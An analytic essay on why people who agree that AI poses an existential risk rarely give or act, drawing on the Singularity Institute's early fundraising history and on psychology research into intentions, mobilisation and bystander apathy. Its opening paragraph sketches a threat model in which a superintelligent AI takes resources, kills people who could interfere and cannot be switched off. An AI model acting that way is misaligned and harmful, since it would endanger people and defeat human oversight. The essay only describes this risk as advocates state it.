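# From agreeing about AI existential risk to acting on it: what advocates tried and what the evidence shows

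## What lies between agreeing that AI is dangerous and acting on it?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Since about 2000, a small but growing group of writers and researchers has argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses one. They argue that engineers may build a machine that plans and invents much better than people do, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to give such a machine goals that are good for people. A machine with other goals might take the resources people need to live, or kill them because they could interfere, and people might be unable to switch it off by then. Many readers have found this convincing, but far fewer have given money, volunteered or changed jobs because of it. Advocates have puzzled over the difference for more than two decades.

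This question is older than any organisation in the field. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky was running a mailing list for people who hoped to see smarter-than-human AI. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, a notice about that list, Yudkowsky (1999) recalled a repeated complaint that the futurist forum it grew out of did not have enough discussion of "what to do now". Another list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), carried its first email on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its members discussed superintelligent AI and existential risks, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, said it preferred advanced topics to going over the basics. A forum like that probably selects for people who already accept the argument that AI is dangerous.

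On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The nonprofit's mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was the community's name for a smarter-than-human AI whose goals are good for people. By 2004 a Singularity Institute bulletin was using the phrase "in-principle supporter" for someone who agreed with the cause but had given it neither money nor time. From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote for a group blog called Overcoming Bias, and in February 2009 he launched LessWrong, a blog and forum about reasoning that became the community's main meeting place.

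An attitude is what a person says they believe or favour, an intention is what they say they will do, and behaviour is what an observer can see them do, such as giving money, signing a real petition or changing jobs. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), a review of the psychological research, also separates intentions to reach a goal, such as getting fit, from intentions to perform a particular act, such as exercising five times a week. An intention to perform an act, such as "I will give $50 on Friday", is much easier to check than a goal such as "I want to help with AI risk".

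Persuasion means changing the attitudes of people who do not yet agree, and mobilisation means getting people who already agree to act. The protest researcher Bert Klandermans made a similar distinction in 1984. Walgrave and Klandermans (2010), in *Patterns of Mobilisation*, describe the two tasks as persuading people of the good cause and "actually bringing people to the streets". People who already agree in principle that AI is dangerous need no more persuading of that, at least in theory.

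### From reading to lasting action

Someone who becomes a lasting supporter has usually gone through about seven steps. They heard the claim, believed it, and thought it important compared with their other concerns. They came to believe that some action would help and that they could take it, which psychologists call an efficacy belief. They then formed an intention to act, acted once, and continued to act.

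Suppose 1,000 people finish an essay arguing that AI could end humanity, and another 1,000 read a much better essay on the same subject, which convinces twice as many. Convinced readers in both groups are equally likely to take each later step toward action.

| Step | Share who pass it | Ordinary essay | Better essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the claim | all | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Believe it | 40% (better essay: 80%) | 400 | 800 |
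| Think it important | 50% | 200 | 400 |
| Believe some available action helps | 20% | 40 | 80 |
| Intend to act | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| Act once | 50% | 10 | 20 |
| Continue | 40% | 4 | 8 |

The better essay convinces 400 more readers but leads only 10 more to act, and 980 still do nothing. Those 10 double the number who act, but doubling the rate at any other step would have the same effect. For example, if belief stays at 40% and the share who think some action helps rises from 20% to 40%, 20 people act. As long as the later rates stay low, only one in forty new believers will act. Belief also has less room to grow, because a 40% rate can increase at most two and a half times, while a 20% rate can increase fivefold.

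Even this estimate overstates the better essay's effect if the extra 400 believers are less keen than the first 400, as people whom only an unusually good essay could convince probably are. If they pass each of the four steps from "important" to "act once" at half the old rate, only one-sixteenth as many will act, which is fewer than one person out of the 400. People won over at a later step may also be less keen, but they have fewer steps left at which to drop out.

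Real protest movements have lost supporters on this scale. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join movements, reports a study by Klandermans and Dirk Oegema of the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles in the 1980s. In their sample, 74% of people opposed the missiles and 4% went to a large demonstration against them, or about one opponent in eighteen. According to Walgrave and Klandermans, nobody took part whom the peace movement had not reached. Those who went also knew others who were going and were not kept away by illness or work. They expected the march to achieve something modest. They hoped it would push the Dutch government to work against the nuclear arms race, but did not expect it to stop the missiles.

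After the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, local residents formed an organisation to keep the plant shut and watch over the clean-up. *Micromobilization* reports that 13% of the residents who agreed with those goals took part in its activities. When researchers asked the rest why they had not, 26% said they did not know the organisation existed, 18% pointed to family and personal preoccupations, and 8% said nobody had invited them. Only 4% denied that the problem was serious. These answers deserve some suspicion, since it is more comfortable to say you were busy than that you didn't care enough. Still, more leaflets about the dangers of radiation were unlikely to recruit people who had never heard of the group.

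Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013) observe in *The social psychology of protest* that "grievances abound while protest does not". They attribute much of this gap to efficacy beliefs. People are more likely to take part the more effective they think protest is, and confidence in what the group can do seems to predict this better than confidence in oneself. Klandermans (2015) adds in *Collective Action* that the belief depends partly on what people expect others to do. Those who expect a low turnout stay at home, which keeps turnout low. The evidence for these links is mostly correlational, so some of the causation may run the other way, with people coming to believe that protest works because they have taken part.

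The steps need not come in order. *Micromobilization* describes interviews with 34 women who had joined a movement. Only 8 had got involved on their own initiative. Many of the women credited a change in their beliefs, but for most that change came after they had met other participants. The sequence is useful for asking where people drop out, but not everyone goes through the steps in that order.

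### When people intend to act and don't

Some people who intend to act never do. Oegema and Klandermans followed Dutch people who said they intended to sign a petition against the missiles. Several months later, 18.2% had changed their minds, and 14.8% of the rest never signed. Assuming nobody who changed their mind signed, about 70% of the original group did, which is a decent rate for something that takes a minute. Both groups of dropouts tended to have weak commitment from the start. Those who changed their minds also lacked support from the people around them, while those who kept their intention but didn't sign had little contact with people who did.

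Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, sort people by whether they intended to act and whether they then acted. Most of the mismatch comes from people who intended to act and didn't, called "inclined abstainers". An earlier review by Paschal Sheeran put the share of intenders who fail to act at about 47%, according to *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of vaccination in Hong Kong. Some people simply forget. In one experiment described by Sheeran and Webb, 8% of healthy young participants forgot what they had intended to do after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when something else divided their attention. Other people miss the moment to act, skip the preparation, stop checking their progress, or turn to a competing goal. A career change, with its months of study and applications, includes nearly all of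 these points at which people can fail, while a donation includes only a few.

### How much behaviour moves when intentions move

Conner and Norman report that across 465 studies, the correlation between what people intend and what they later do is 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is little evidence of how much behaviour would change if someone changed people's intentions. A person who gave to charity last year is likely both to intend to give this year and to give, but the intention may contribute nothing if they give out of habit or because a standing order is still running. When researchers take past behaviour into account, the figure drops to 0.22, and other hidden causes of both intention and behaviour may still be inflating it.

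A randomised trial deals with this. Researchers assign people by chance to receive a message or not, then compare what the two groups do. If the groups are large enough, they will be about equal in habits, incomes and temperaments, and in traits nobody thought to measure. Any difference in what they do that is larger than luck would produce then comes from the message.

In a meta-analysis, *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) pooled the results of 47 experiments of this sort in which the treatment had clearly strengthened people's intentions, to measure how much their behaviour also changed. On average, intentions changed by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36.

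d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If individual differences follow a bell curve, d = 0.66 means that the average person in the treated group had a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group. For behaviour, d = 0.36 puts the average treated person above about 64% of the untreated group. Both figures would be 50% if the treatment had no effect.

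If we assume that people act once some underlying inclination crosses a threshold, we can roughly estimate how a shift in that inclination changes the share who take a yes-or-no action. A shift of 0.36 standard deviations would raise that share from 10% to about 18%, or from 1% to about 2.5%. The second case looks more like quitting a job over AI risk.

The effect on behaviour (d = 0.36) is real, then, and roughly half the size of the change in intention, but the change in intention may not account for all of it. Conner and Norman report that Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments whose treatments did not noticeably change intentions (d = 0.07), yet behaviour still changed by 0.20. Some treatments evidently work in other ways, perhaps by making people more confident that they can do the thing. Compared with those 15 experiments, the ones that did change intentions produced 0.59 more change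 in intention but only 0.16 more change in behaviour. This comparison is cruder than the headline result, since nobody randomly assigned the experiments to succeed or fail at changing intentions, but it suggests that 0.36 is a high estimate of the effect of intentions alone.

Later reviews of narrower topics found both smaller and larger effects. Rhodes and Dickau pooled 11 experiments on exercise, in which intentions changed by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15. McDermott and colleagues pooled 25 on exercise and healthy eating and found changes of 0.64 and 0.41. None of these experiments dealt with preventing human extinction. Someone who takes up running can feel the benefit, while a donor to AI safety research may never learn whether the money helped.

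Conner and Norman also cite a 2016 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues of 87 treatments that changed attitudes. Attitudes moved by 0.47 and behaviour by 0.38. Researchers in this field usually ask how people feel about doing a particular thing, for example whether "my avoiding red meat" is good or bad. The equivalent here would be asking whether giving money to a small nonprofit is a good idea. A reader who becomes convinced that AI could kill everyone may have no opinion on that yet, so the meta-analysis doesn't show that convincing people of the danger is nearly enough to make them act.

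### Stronger and weaker evidence

Trials often report their results in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 10% of the untreated group signs a petition and 30% of the treated group does, the effect is 20 percentage points. That is also a tripling, so it helps to know the starting level. Good trials are also preregistered, meaning that the researchers file a dated plan before they see the data, stating what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Without such a plan, they can measure ten outcomes and report whichever one came out well, even if they don't intend to mislead. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) preregistered two experiments, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, in which talking to an AI model raised petition signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

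Much of what we know about advocacy on AI risk comes from weaker sources, such as self-reports. People misremember and tend to give answers that make them look good. Their accounts are especially unreliable about why they acted. An activist may well name the argument that convinced them and leave out the friend who brought them along.

Surveys taken before and after an event can show a change that the event didn't cause. For example, the share of students on an AI risk course who plan to work on the problem might rise from 20% in the first week to 35% in the last. An alarming new AI system may have come out in between. Bored students may have dropped out before the second survey, which could raise the share even if nobody changed their plans. People also tend to sign up for courses when their interest is already rising. Randomly assigning some applicants to a comparison group that doesn't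 take the course would address the first and third problems, because both groups would see the same news and have the same rising interest, and researchers could subtract the comparison group's change. They would still need to follow up with students who dropped out.

Measuring only intentions is easy, but researchers disagree about how useful it is. In a 2025 exchange over climate messages, Dablander and colleagues argued that such studies must measure behaviour to support meaningful conclusions. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Dablander et al*, agreed that intentions and behaviour are distinct but defended work on intentions as a foundation for changing behaviour. Webb and Sheeran's data give this defence some support, since treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57. But this is a tendency across many experiments,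 and an individual campaign may not follow it. *#LetsUnlitterUK* tested a treatment designed to get people to post messages against littering. The treatment raised their intentions to post, but there was no sign that it changed how much they posted.

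## How did the Singularity Institute first ask for money and help?

Nearly four years before the institute existed, Yudkowsky did not want to raise money from the public. Subscribers to a futurist mailing list were discussing how to fund work toward the singularity, meaning the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, and someone had suggested raising money at Star Trek conventions. In *Plan in Advance*, Yudkowsky (1996) replied that this was impractical, "but at least it's something". He thought a project with short-term prospects should go to venture capitalists, and one too long-term or too dangerous for them needed a single rich backer. Anything else, he wrote, was "just *asking* to become a cult".

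In March 1999 Yudkowsky set up the Singularitarian mailing list to pool its members' time, brains, influence and money, and barred general debate about the future from it. On 1 January 2000 he published two documents that explained what he wanted from readers. *The Singularitarian Principles* defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end", which excluded readers who agreed but did nothing. Defining a word this way doesn't make anyone act, but it made it clear that he was asking for work as well as agreement.

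The other document was a plan for that work. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) tried to list the technologies, resources and actions needed to reach the singularity, and proposed founding an institution to handle them. The table of contents he posted in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* gives some idea of his priorities. He wrote 12 kilobytes on funding, grants and donations, 16 on patents that might get in the way, and 5 on a section headed "Volunteers: Good or bad?" He also planned to develop the software as an open-source project, which would have given many sympathetic programmers work to do.

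Within weeks of founding the Singularity Institute in July 2000, Yudkowsky declared much of the document obsolete, including the open-source method. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) explained that he used to picture the whole human race networking its computers to build the first self-improving AI, but had now "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary machines. Another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, asked where she could find the development plans and "the funding and staffing plan". The answer mattered to supporters. A worldwide project can use almost anyone who can program, but a small team needs a few exceptional people and somebody to pay them, so most readers would have had little left to offer except money.

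In these first appeals, Yudkowsky was also mainly asking people to help bring superintelligence about, not to prevent a catastrophe. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he realised sometime between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Any response to the appeals of 2000 is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to a warning.

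### One patron, then none

Yudkowsky argued that a small cause deserved money because donations would do more in a neglected place. In April 2000, the writers David Brin and Kevin Kelly asked what people would do with a vast sum, which Kelly set at a billion dollars to be spent in five years. Yudkowsky (2000) answered in *The Brin/Kelly challenge* that "originality is the key to effectiveness". He reasoned that ten million dollars makes relatively little difference to a popular and well-funded cause because so many other forces are already pushing and pulling on it. This efficacy argument works only if the neglected project can use the money well, which Samantha Atkins asked about nine months later.

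The institute could not offer donors a tax deduction until April 2001. That month the Foresight Institute (2001), a nanotechnology nonprofit, published Yudkowsky's announcement that the Singularity Institute had become a tax-exempt public charity and would take donations by cheque, credit card or PayPal. In September 2002 the institute appointed a volunteer coordinator, Christian Rovner, and in October it opened a mailing list for volunteers.

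Yudkowsky's own pay still came from his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, who gave him a research fellowship of $24,000 a year and let him live rent-free in a property they owned. In November 2002 their own financial troubles forced them to stop. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, told the community that replacing the money and the housing would take about $32,000 a year, though he could survive on $24,000 if he gave up things like conferences. An earlier major donor had covered the next four months. After that he would live on his savings, and when those ran low he would look for a job that left him some energy for research. He said he would consider having to take such a job a failure, because the research could not realistically be done part-time.

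His request was admirably specific about how much he needed, by when, and what would happen if he didn't get it. He mostly asked readers for introductions, and asked them not to write in just to say how nice it would be if Bill Gates helped. He expected little from big private foundations because he thought their interests were too narrow, their funding cycles were too slow, and their committee members were afraid of looking foolish to each other. He had more hope for a small foundation whose one or two founders could decide quickly, and thought a rich individual was the most likely source of money.

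An ordinary donor who wanted to pay for Yudkowsky's research also had to know to release the gift specifically for his fellowship. He was a director of the institute as well as its researcher, so under a rule the institute had set itself, the fellowship could draw only on gifts released in this way.

### The bulletin of May 2004

In March 2004 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) named Tyler Emerson, its first specialist in raising money and support, as executive director. Two months later he sent out the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004). He asked readers for at least seven things: to fund a matching drive, give regularly, help build a campaign website, join the programming team, volunteer, come to a weekly chat and tell their friends.

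In the matching drive, called the "$10,000 Challenge Grant Challenge", major donors would pledge to match other people's gifts up to $10,000, so the drive could raise $20,000. All the money would go toward a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The drive would run for 90 days once Emerson had pledges for the full $10,000. When the bulletin went out, he had one pledge, for $2,000, from a supporter named Jason Joachim, so small donors could not take part until large donors pledged another $8,000.

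Emerson asked everyone else for money. He thanked the people who had given in March and April for taking "that very crucial step" and wrote, "we ask that each in-principle supporter become a regular donor". The amount could be $10 or $1,000. He then listed the nine donors, one of them anonymous, and what each had given.

Emerson listed five of the nine as monthly donors but did not say whether each had paid once or twice in the two months, which slightly affects the totals.

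| Donors | Monthly gifts counted once | Monthly gifts counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Edwin Evans | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Mikko Rauhala | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Five monthly donors | $280 | $560 |
| Two one-time donors | $400 | $400 |
| Total | $8,880 | $9,160 |
| Evans's share | 79% | 76% |

Either way, one man gave more than three-quarters of the money, and he and Rauhala together gave about nine-tenths. The five monthly donors would have needed 25 months to match Evans's gift. Three of them gave $10 a month, and 200 people would have had to give that much for a year to cover even the $24,000 fellowship the Atkinses had once paid.

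Printing the list probably had mixed effects. It showed readers that real people gave, some of them very little, and it gave donors public credit. It also revealed that only nine people had given in two months. Klandermans's point that people stay home from protests when they expect a low turnout may apply to giving too. But a reader could also have concluded that a tenth donor was badly needed. Emerson did not test the bulletin with and without the list, so we can't tell which effect was larger.

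He also thanked nine volunteers by name, and singled out Rovner for making progress every week for eight weeks. Another, Michael Anissimov, had volunteered for two years and had just become the institute's advocacy director. None of the named donors is on the volunteer list, so the two lists together come to 17 or 18 people, depending on whether the anonymous donor was also a volunteer.

Nobody seems to have counted the people who agreed with the institute, so we can't tell what share of them those 17 or 18 were. If there were 100 in-principle supporters, the institute was doing rather well, but if there were 5,000, it had persuaded fewer than one in 250 to act. Emerson's phrase shows that he thought some supporters gave nothing, but not how many.

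Volunteers met in an online chat room every Sunday at 7 p.m. Eastern time to discuss "planning and action". These meetings were sensible because they gave people a fixed time to turn up and let them meet others who were already helping. Such personal contact was associated with taking part in the Dutch protests. For the rest of his recruiting, Emerson relied on businessman W. Clement Stone's saying that if you tell everybody your plans, somebody will want to help. He pointed readers to a web page of openings and asked them to write in if they could contribute that year. People who vaguely wanted to help still had to pick a task, decide they were good enough at it and send the email.

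The most concrete job was a website called *3 Laws Unsafe*. The film *I, Robot* was due out on 16 July, 59 days after the bulletin. It drew on Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that obey three built-in laws, beginning with a ban on harming humans. Emerson thought many people saw the laws as a solution to the problem of making AI moral, and he wanted filmgoers who searched the web to find criticism of them. He asked for designers to build the site as a blog, writers, and promoters to raise its search ranking for terms related to the film. The site was meant to persuade people who had never worried about AI, but it also gave people who already agreed a definite task that had a deadline and used common skills.

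The other vacancy, which few readers could have filled, was for programmers with expertise in software engineering and cognitive science. They would build what Emerson said would be the world's first artificial general intelligence. The team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky, and the institute wanted "the very best we can find". Qualified volunteers might start immediately, but the project had to wait, because the institute had a policy of not beginning anything with a major potential for existential risk until someone had proven that the net result would be good for humanity. Yudkowsky's theory of how to do that was unfinished. The policy was responsible, but it meant asking people to rearrange their careers around a project with no start date.

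The reasons Emerson gave for helping were more hopeful than frightening. He mentioned existential risk when explaining the policy on starting the project, but in summing up the institute's purpose at the end, he wrote that greater intelligence would make problems such as Alzheimer's and AIDS much easier to solve. He called the institute a rare chance for "rational philanthropy".

### Did $10 matter?

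A reader of the bulletin might have wondered what $10 could do for a project meant to transform the world. Emerson linked to a page headed "Why Even Small Donations Matter". One of the institute's arguments for small gifts, which is better than it sounds, came from US tax law.

To remain a public charity, an organisation had to get at least 10% of its support, and preferably a third, from the public over a four-year period. Each person's gifts counted as public support only up to 2% of the organisation's total support for that period, so a charity with a single donor would have 2% public support.

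To see how much this could matter, suppose the two months covered by the bulletin's list had been the whole four-year period, with the monthly gifts counted twice. The total would be $9,160, and each donor would count for at most 2% of that, or about $183. Evans's $7,000 and Rauhala's $1,200 would each be cut to $183, as would the gifts of four other donors who gave $200 or $300 each. The three who gave $10 a month would count in full, at $20 each. Public support would come to about $1,160, or 13% of the total, which is only just above the minimum. Nine donors could never reach a third under this rule, because nine times 2% is 18%.

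Small gifts could thus let a charity accept more from large donors. If the charity is aiming for one-third public support, each extra dollar in small gifts lets it accept roughly two more from a big donor. At the 10% minimum, the figure is roughly nine. Both ratios are better than the dollar-for-dollar match Emerson was trying to arrange, but they hold only when the charity is close to the limit and a big donor is waiting to give more. The institute said at one point that it was running short of public support. A donor who believed this had good reason to think a $10 gift was worth making, though the public support test has probably motivated few people to give.

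### Papers instead of appeals

In October 2004 some subscribers to the SL4 list were discussing whether the research could instead be supported through academia, by publishing papers and finding a research post at a university. In the thread "SIAI: Donate Today and Tomorrow", Robin Lee Powell had remarked that Yudkowsky had no PhD, which "pretty much rules out this avenue of approach". Medina (2004), in *Re: SIAI: Donate Today and Tomorrow*, thought Powell was quite wrong.

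Jeff Medina pointed out that many respected journals and conferences review papers without knowing who wrote them, so a missing degree could not count against the author. He added that universities care more about a record of good research than about any particular degree, and that the physicist Freeman Dyson had made a career as a professor without a doctorate. If not having a doctorate became a problem, Yudkowsky could get one. PhD students receive a living stipend, and outside the United States he could avoid two years of coursework. A few universities would even award a doctorate for published work, together with a paper explaining what it contributed to the field. Medina thought Yudkowsky might be better placed to do his research even as a student than he was under the current arrangement.

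Medina's plan was a serious alternative to asking in-principle supporters for money. The institute wanted donations in 2004 largely to pay one man a subsistence salary, which a stipend might have covered. Published papers might also have helped with the foundations Yudkowsky had written off two years earlier, since a committee afraid of looking foolish would risk less embarrassment by funding a researcher with a record in good journals. This argument about foundations is a guess, and Medina did not make it. He also did not claim that credentials would turn readers who agreed into donors. The obvious difficulty with his plan was that a university would have had to want, or at least tolerate, research on Friendly AI in 2004.

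### Where the money came from

In *SIAI—An Examination*, Brandon Reinhart (2011) went through the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009 and found that most of the money came from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and several other large donors. Reinhart, who had no connection with the institute and had never given to it, had expected to find a broad base of small donors, mostly futurism enthusiasts and readers of LessWrong.

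At the end of 2004 the institute had about $32,450. Donations rose sharply from 2006, when a drive backed by Thiel's money finished matching up to $100,000 in gifts. Reinhart attributed the rise to new large donors. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. These three gifts totaled $323,000, most of the institute's donations that year. To replace Thiel's gift alone, the institute would have needed more than 1,000 people giving $10 a month.

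If the appeals to ordinary supporters were meant to fund the institute through many small regular gifts, they had not succeeded by 2009. But tax filings record who gave large sums, not why, and some of the large donors may have first heard of the institute through a public appeal. An appeal could also have doubled the number of small donors with hardly any effect on the total, most of which came from three people. Nobody withheld the appeals from some supporters to see whether they gave less, so we can't tell from the filings how many gifts the appeals produced.

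The same problem affects the institute's biggest public effort of these years, the Singularity Summit, a conference it started in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Admission was free until 2008. Reinhart believed that the Summit would "plant seeds" for later fundraising, but acknowledged that such benefits are hard to measure because they come long after the event. He also thought relying on large donors was risky. The institute's reserves would not have covered a year's spending, so losing one or two large donors could have forced it to cut back, much as the Atkinses' withdrawal had nearly ended Yudkowsky's fellowship.

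The institute expected to need far more money later. In February 2011 it told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year once the groundwork and the team were ready. Raising even $1 million a year would take more than 8,000 people giving $10 a month. In its *Transparency and Financials*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute counts 4,488 distinct donors since 2000 and names ten that have given at least $500,000 each. The ten include Thiel's foundation and Edwin Evans, who gave the $7,000 in spring 2004. An appeal that brings in one such donor can pay for itself many times over, even if every other reader ignores it. But Evans's gifts don't show that the bulletin worked, because he had already given when Emerson sent it.

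Reinhart had been something like a supporter in principle. He worried about existential risk and wrote, "I feel that I should do more." Shortly before he began his review, he had pledged enough to send one person to a training camp the institute was running. By his own account, going through the filings made him more supportive. He had half expected the institute to be losing money, but found that it had run a surplus in every year but one and seemed to spend carefully. He decided to give more than he had pledged, without having heard any new argument about AI, but had not yet settled on an amount.

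## Why did people who agreed not act, according to the community itself?

Reinhart decided to give more after seeing the institute's accounts, which suggests that doubts about the organisation had held him back. But the community's own writers mostly thought that people who agreed and did nothing were making some kind of mistake, which they explained with ideas from psychology.

### Numbers too large to feel

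People sometimes asked Yudkowsky why, if an existential risk was real, so few people were doing anything about it. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives ten quick answers and an eleventh that he took more seriously. Most of the ten are reasons for not believing in the risk at all, such as that nobody remembers a past extinction, or that films have taught audiences to expect someone to save the world. These reasons don't explain why people who already agree fail to act, and scope neglect is a better candidate.

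Scope neglect means failing to care more about a problem when it is larger. In the experiment Yudkowsky described, researchers told three groups that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how much extra tax they would accept to pay for nets. The groups told that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds gave average answers of $80, $78 and $88. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and decide how much they would pay based on that image. Another is that they pay for the good feeling of helping, which is about the same however many birds are saved.

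The same thing happens with human lives. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the stated risk, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, raised what people would pay only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. If each tenfold increase in risk adds the same amount, about $4, people would pay only about $12 more to prevent a disaster that kills eight billion people than one that kills eight million. Nobody knows whether the pattern extends that far, but it illustrates Yudkowsky's point that a larger death toll "adds one more zero on paper".

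Scope neglect might explain why believers don't give half their income or change careers, but it doesn't explain why they give nothing. The people in the first group said they would pay $80 for 2,000 birds. A reader who feels no more strongly about human extinction than about those birds should still be willing to give $80, which is more than several of the donors in the 2004 bulletin gave. The amounts were also only what people said they would pay, and Yudkowsky had no comparable data on people who agreed with him about AI.

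### Waiting for someone else to move

Yudkowsky's eleventh answer was bystander apathy, the tendency of people in groups to do less in an emergency than people on their own. Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room under the door. When people were alone in the room, 75% reported it. Someone in a group of three unsuspecting people reported it only 38% of the time. If each of the three had independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would have done so about 98% of the time. To get down to 38%, each person's chance must fall to about 15%. When the other two people were actors who ignored the smoke, the subject reported it 10% of the time.

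Psychologists usually give two reasons for this. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that someone else will deal with the problem. The other is pluralistic ignorance. People who are unsure whether they are looking at an emergency try to appear calm while they check how others are reacting, so everyone sees other people looking calm. Yudkowsky thought that people who asked why nobody was acting on existential risk might be checking others' reactions in the same way.

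Yudkowsky (2009) returned to the subject on LessWrong in *Bystander Apathy*. He noted that simple selfishness cannot explain the smoke experiment, since the subjects might have been in danger themselves. He also believed that people who hear about the bystander effect become much less prone to it. If so, regular LessWrong readers should have resisted it better than most, although Yudkowsky wondered what happens in a crowd where everyone has heard of it. A commenter added that in another of Latané and Darley's experiments, 70% of pairs of friends helped, compared with 40% of pairs of strangers.

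Neither mechanism fits in-principle supporters very well. Diffusion of responsibility requires a belief that someone else is handling the problem, but readers of the 2004 bulletin could see that only nine people had given money in two months. Pluralistic ignorance affects people who can't tell whether there is an emergency, and in-principle supporters have at least said that there is one. Pluralistic ignorance could still make them feel less urgency, since they may accept the argument and then spend their days among colleagues who are plainly not worried about extinction.

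A day after the bystander post, Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *Collective Apathy and the Internet* that bystander apathy is worse in online groups, because their members are mostly strangers who can't see each other, don't know how many others are present, and won't lose their reputations if they do nothing. His suggestions included showing the names and photographs of the first people to help, and a video of someone asking for help.

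Several commenters disagreed that the internet was bad at getting people to act together. They pointed out that Reddit users had rallied around a mistreated cat called Dusty, an anonymous crowd had taken on the Church of Scientology, and volunteers had built large open-source programs. One commenter observed that the internet's successes mostly involved a single outrageous incident and took little time, and proposed asking why it was so good at "Dusty the Cat style operations" and so bad at ending world hunger. This is a better question because anonymity and crowd size were much the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. Preventing an AI catastrophe is much more like ending world hunger, because it has no single culprit and no obvious point when the work is done.

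### Only the objections were public

Yudkowsky's *Why Our Kind Can’t Cooperate* (2009) offers evidence from an annual fundraising appeal he wrote "during the early years" of a nonprofit he declined to name, almost certainly the Singularity Institute. He put some poetry into the appeal and sent it to several mailing lists. A later repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, dates the essay to 20 March.

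Almost immediately after the appeal, people began explaining on the lists why they would not donate. Some questioned the nonprofit's basic philosophy. Others suggested different sources of funding but didn't offer to contact any of them. Meanwhile, donations were arriving through PayPal, some with notes saying the appeal had finally prompted the sender to act. But no donors posted on the lists, so those who looked there the next day found only reasons why they shouldn't have given.

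Yudkowsky contrasted this with his family's synagogue, where members called out their pledges from their seats and anyone with an objection raised it at another time. He blamed the difference on a culture among programmers, science-fiction fans and libertarians in which people show their intelligence by disagreeing. He wrote that a conference audience would accept three objections in a row but find it deeply creepy if three people in a row simply praised the speaker. He also thought these people were ashamed of strong feelings because they confused being rational with being unemotional. He wanted people to voice agreement as well as criticism.

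This is the best-observed of the community's explanations, because Yudkowsky could see both the public objections and the private donations. But it assumes that some readers would have given if a few donors had spoken up, and he couldn't see those readers. The people who did donate had acted despite the silence. He gave no totals, and he was recalling the episode some years later.

The objections may also have been good ones. The episode resembles a 2004 mailing-list thread in which Jeff Medina suggested that Yudkowsky seek a university stipend, although Yudkowsky didn't give the year. If this was the thread he meant, at least one of the alternatives he mocked as "brilliant ideas" was a fairly detailed plan.

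### Goals without habits

Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute, thought the problem was much more general. In *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), she took up another writer's example of a man who wants to be the best comedian ever and decides to prepare by watching old Garfield cartoons. She compared him to an eight-year-old taking a calculus test. The child fails because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones, not because of a hidden fear of success. Likewise, most things a person might do about a goal achieve very little.

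Salamon listed eight things that people don't do automatically: ask what they are trying to achieve, ask how they would know if they had achieved it, become curious about useful information, gather that information, test different methods, concentrate on the ones that work, check that they really want the goal, and arrange their surroundings and company to stay motivated. Instead, they act from habit or pick something that feels associated with the goal.

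Her explanation was that the part of the mind that reasons in words has little control over the part that motivates. She knew she was safe on the glass floor of a tall building but didn't feel safe, and she thought she could train the feeling by walking across the floor often enough. Similarly, someone can follow every step of an argument about AI and feel no motivation to act on it.

Her evidence was all everyday examples like these, such as people who train for years to earn more but don't spend a few hours comparing salaries, and people who type all day but never learn to touch-type. She wasn't writing about AI risk and didn't measure anything. But the research on inclined abstainers supports her general picture, because many people do fail to carry out intentions they sincerely hold. Her account also fits the fact that supporters often do a good deal that is vaguely related to the cause,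 such as reading and arguing about it, which scope neglect and bystander apathy don't explain. One commenter on her post accused LessWrong of this, writing that "Talking about biases is fun, working on them is hard."

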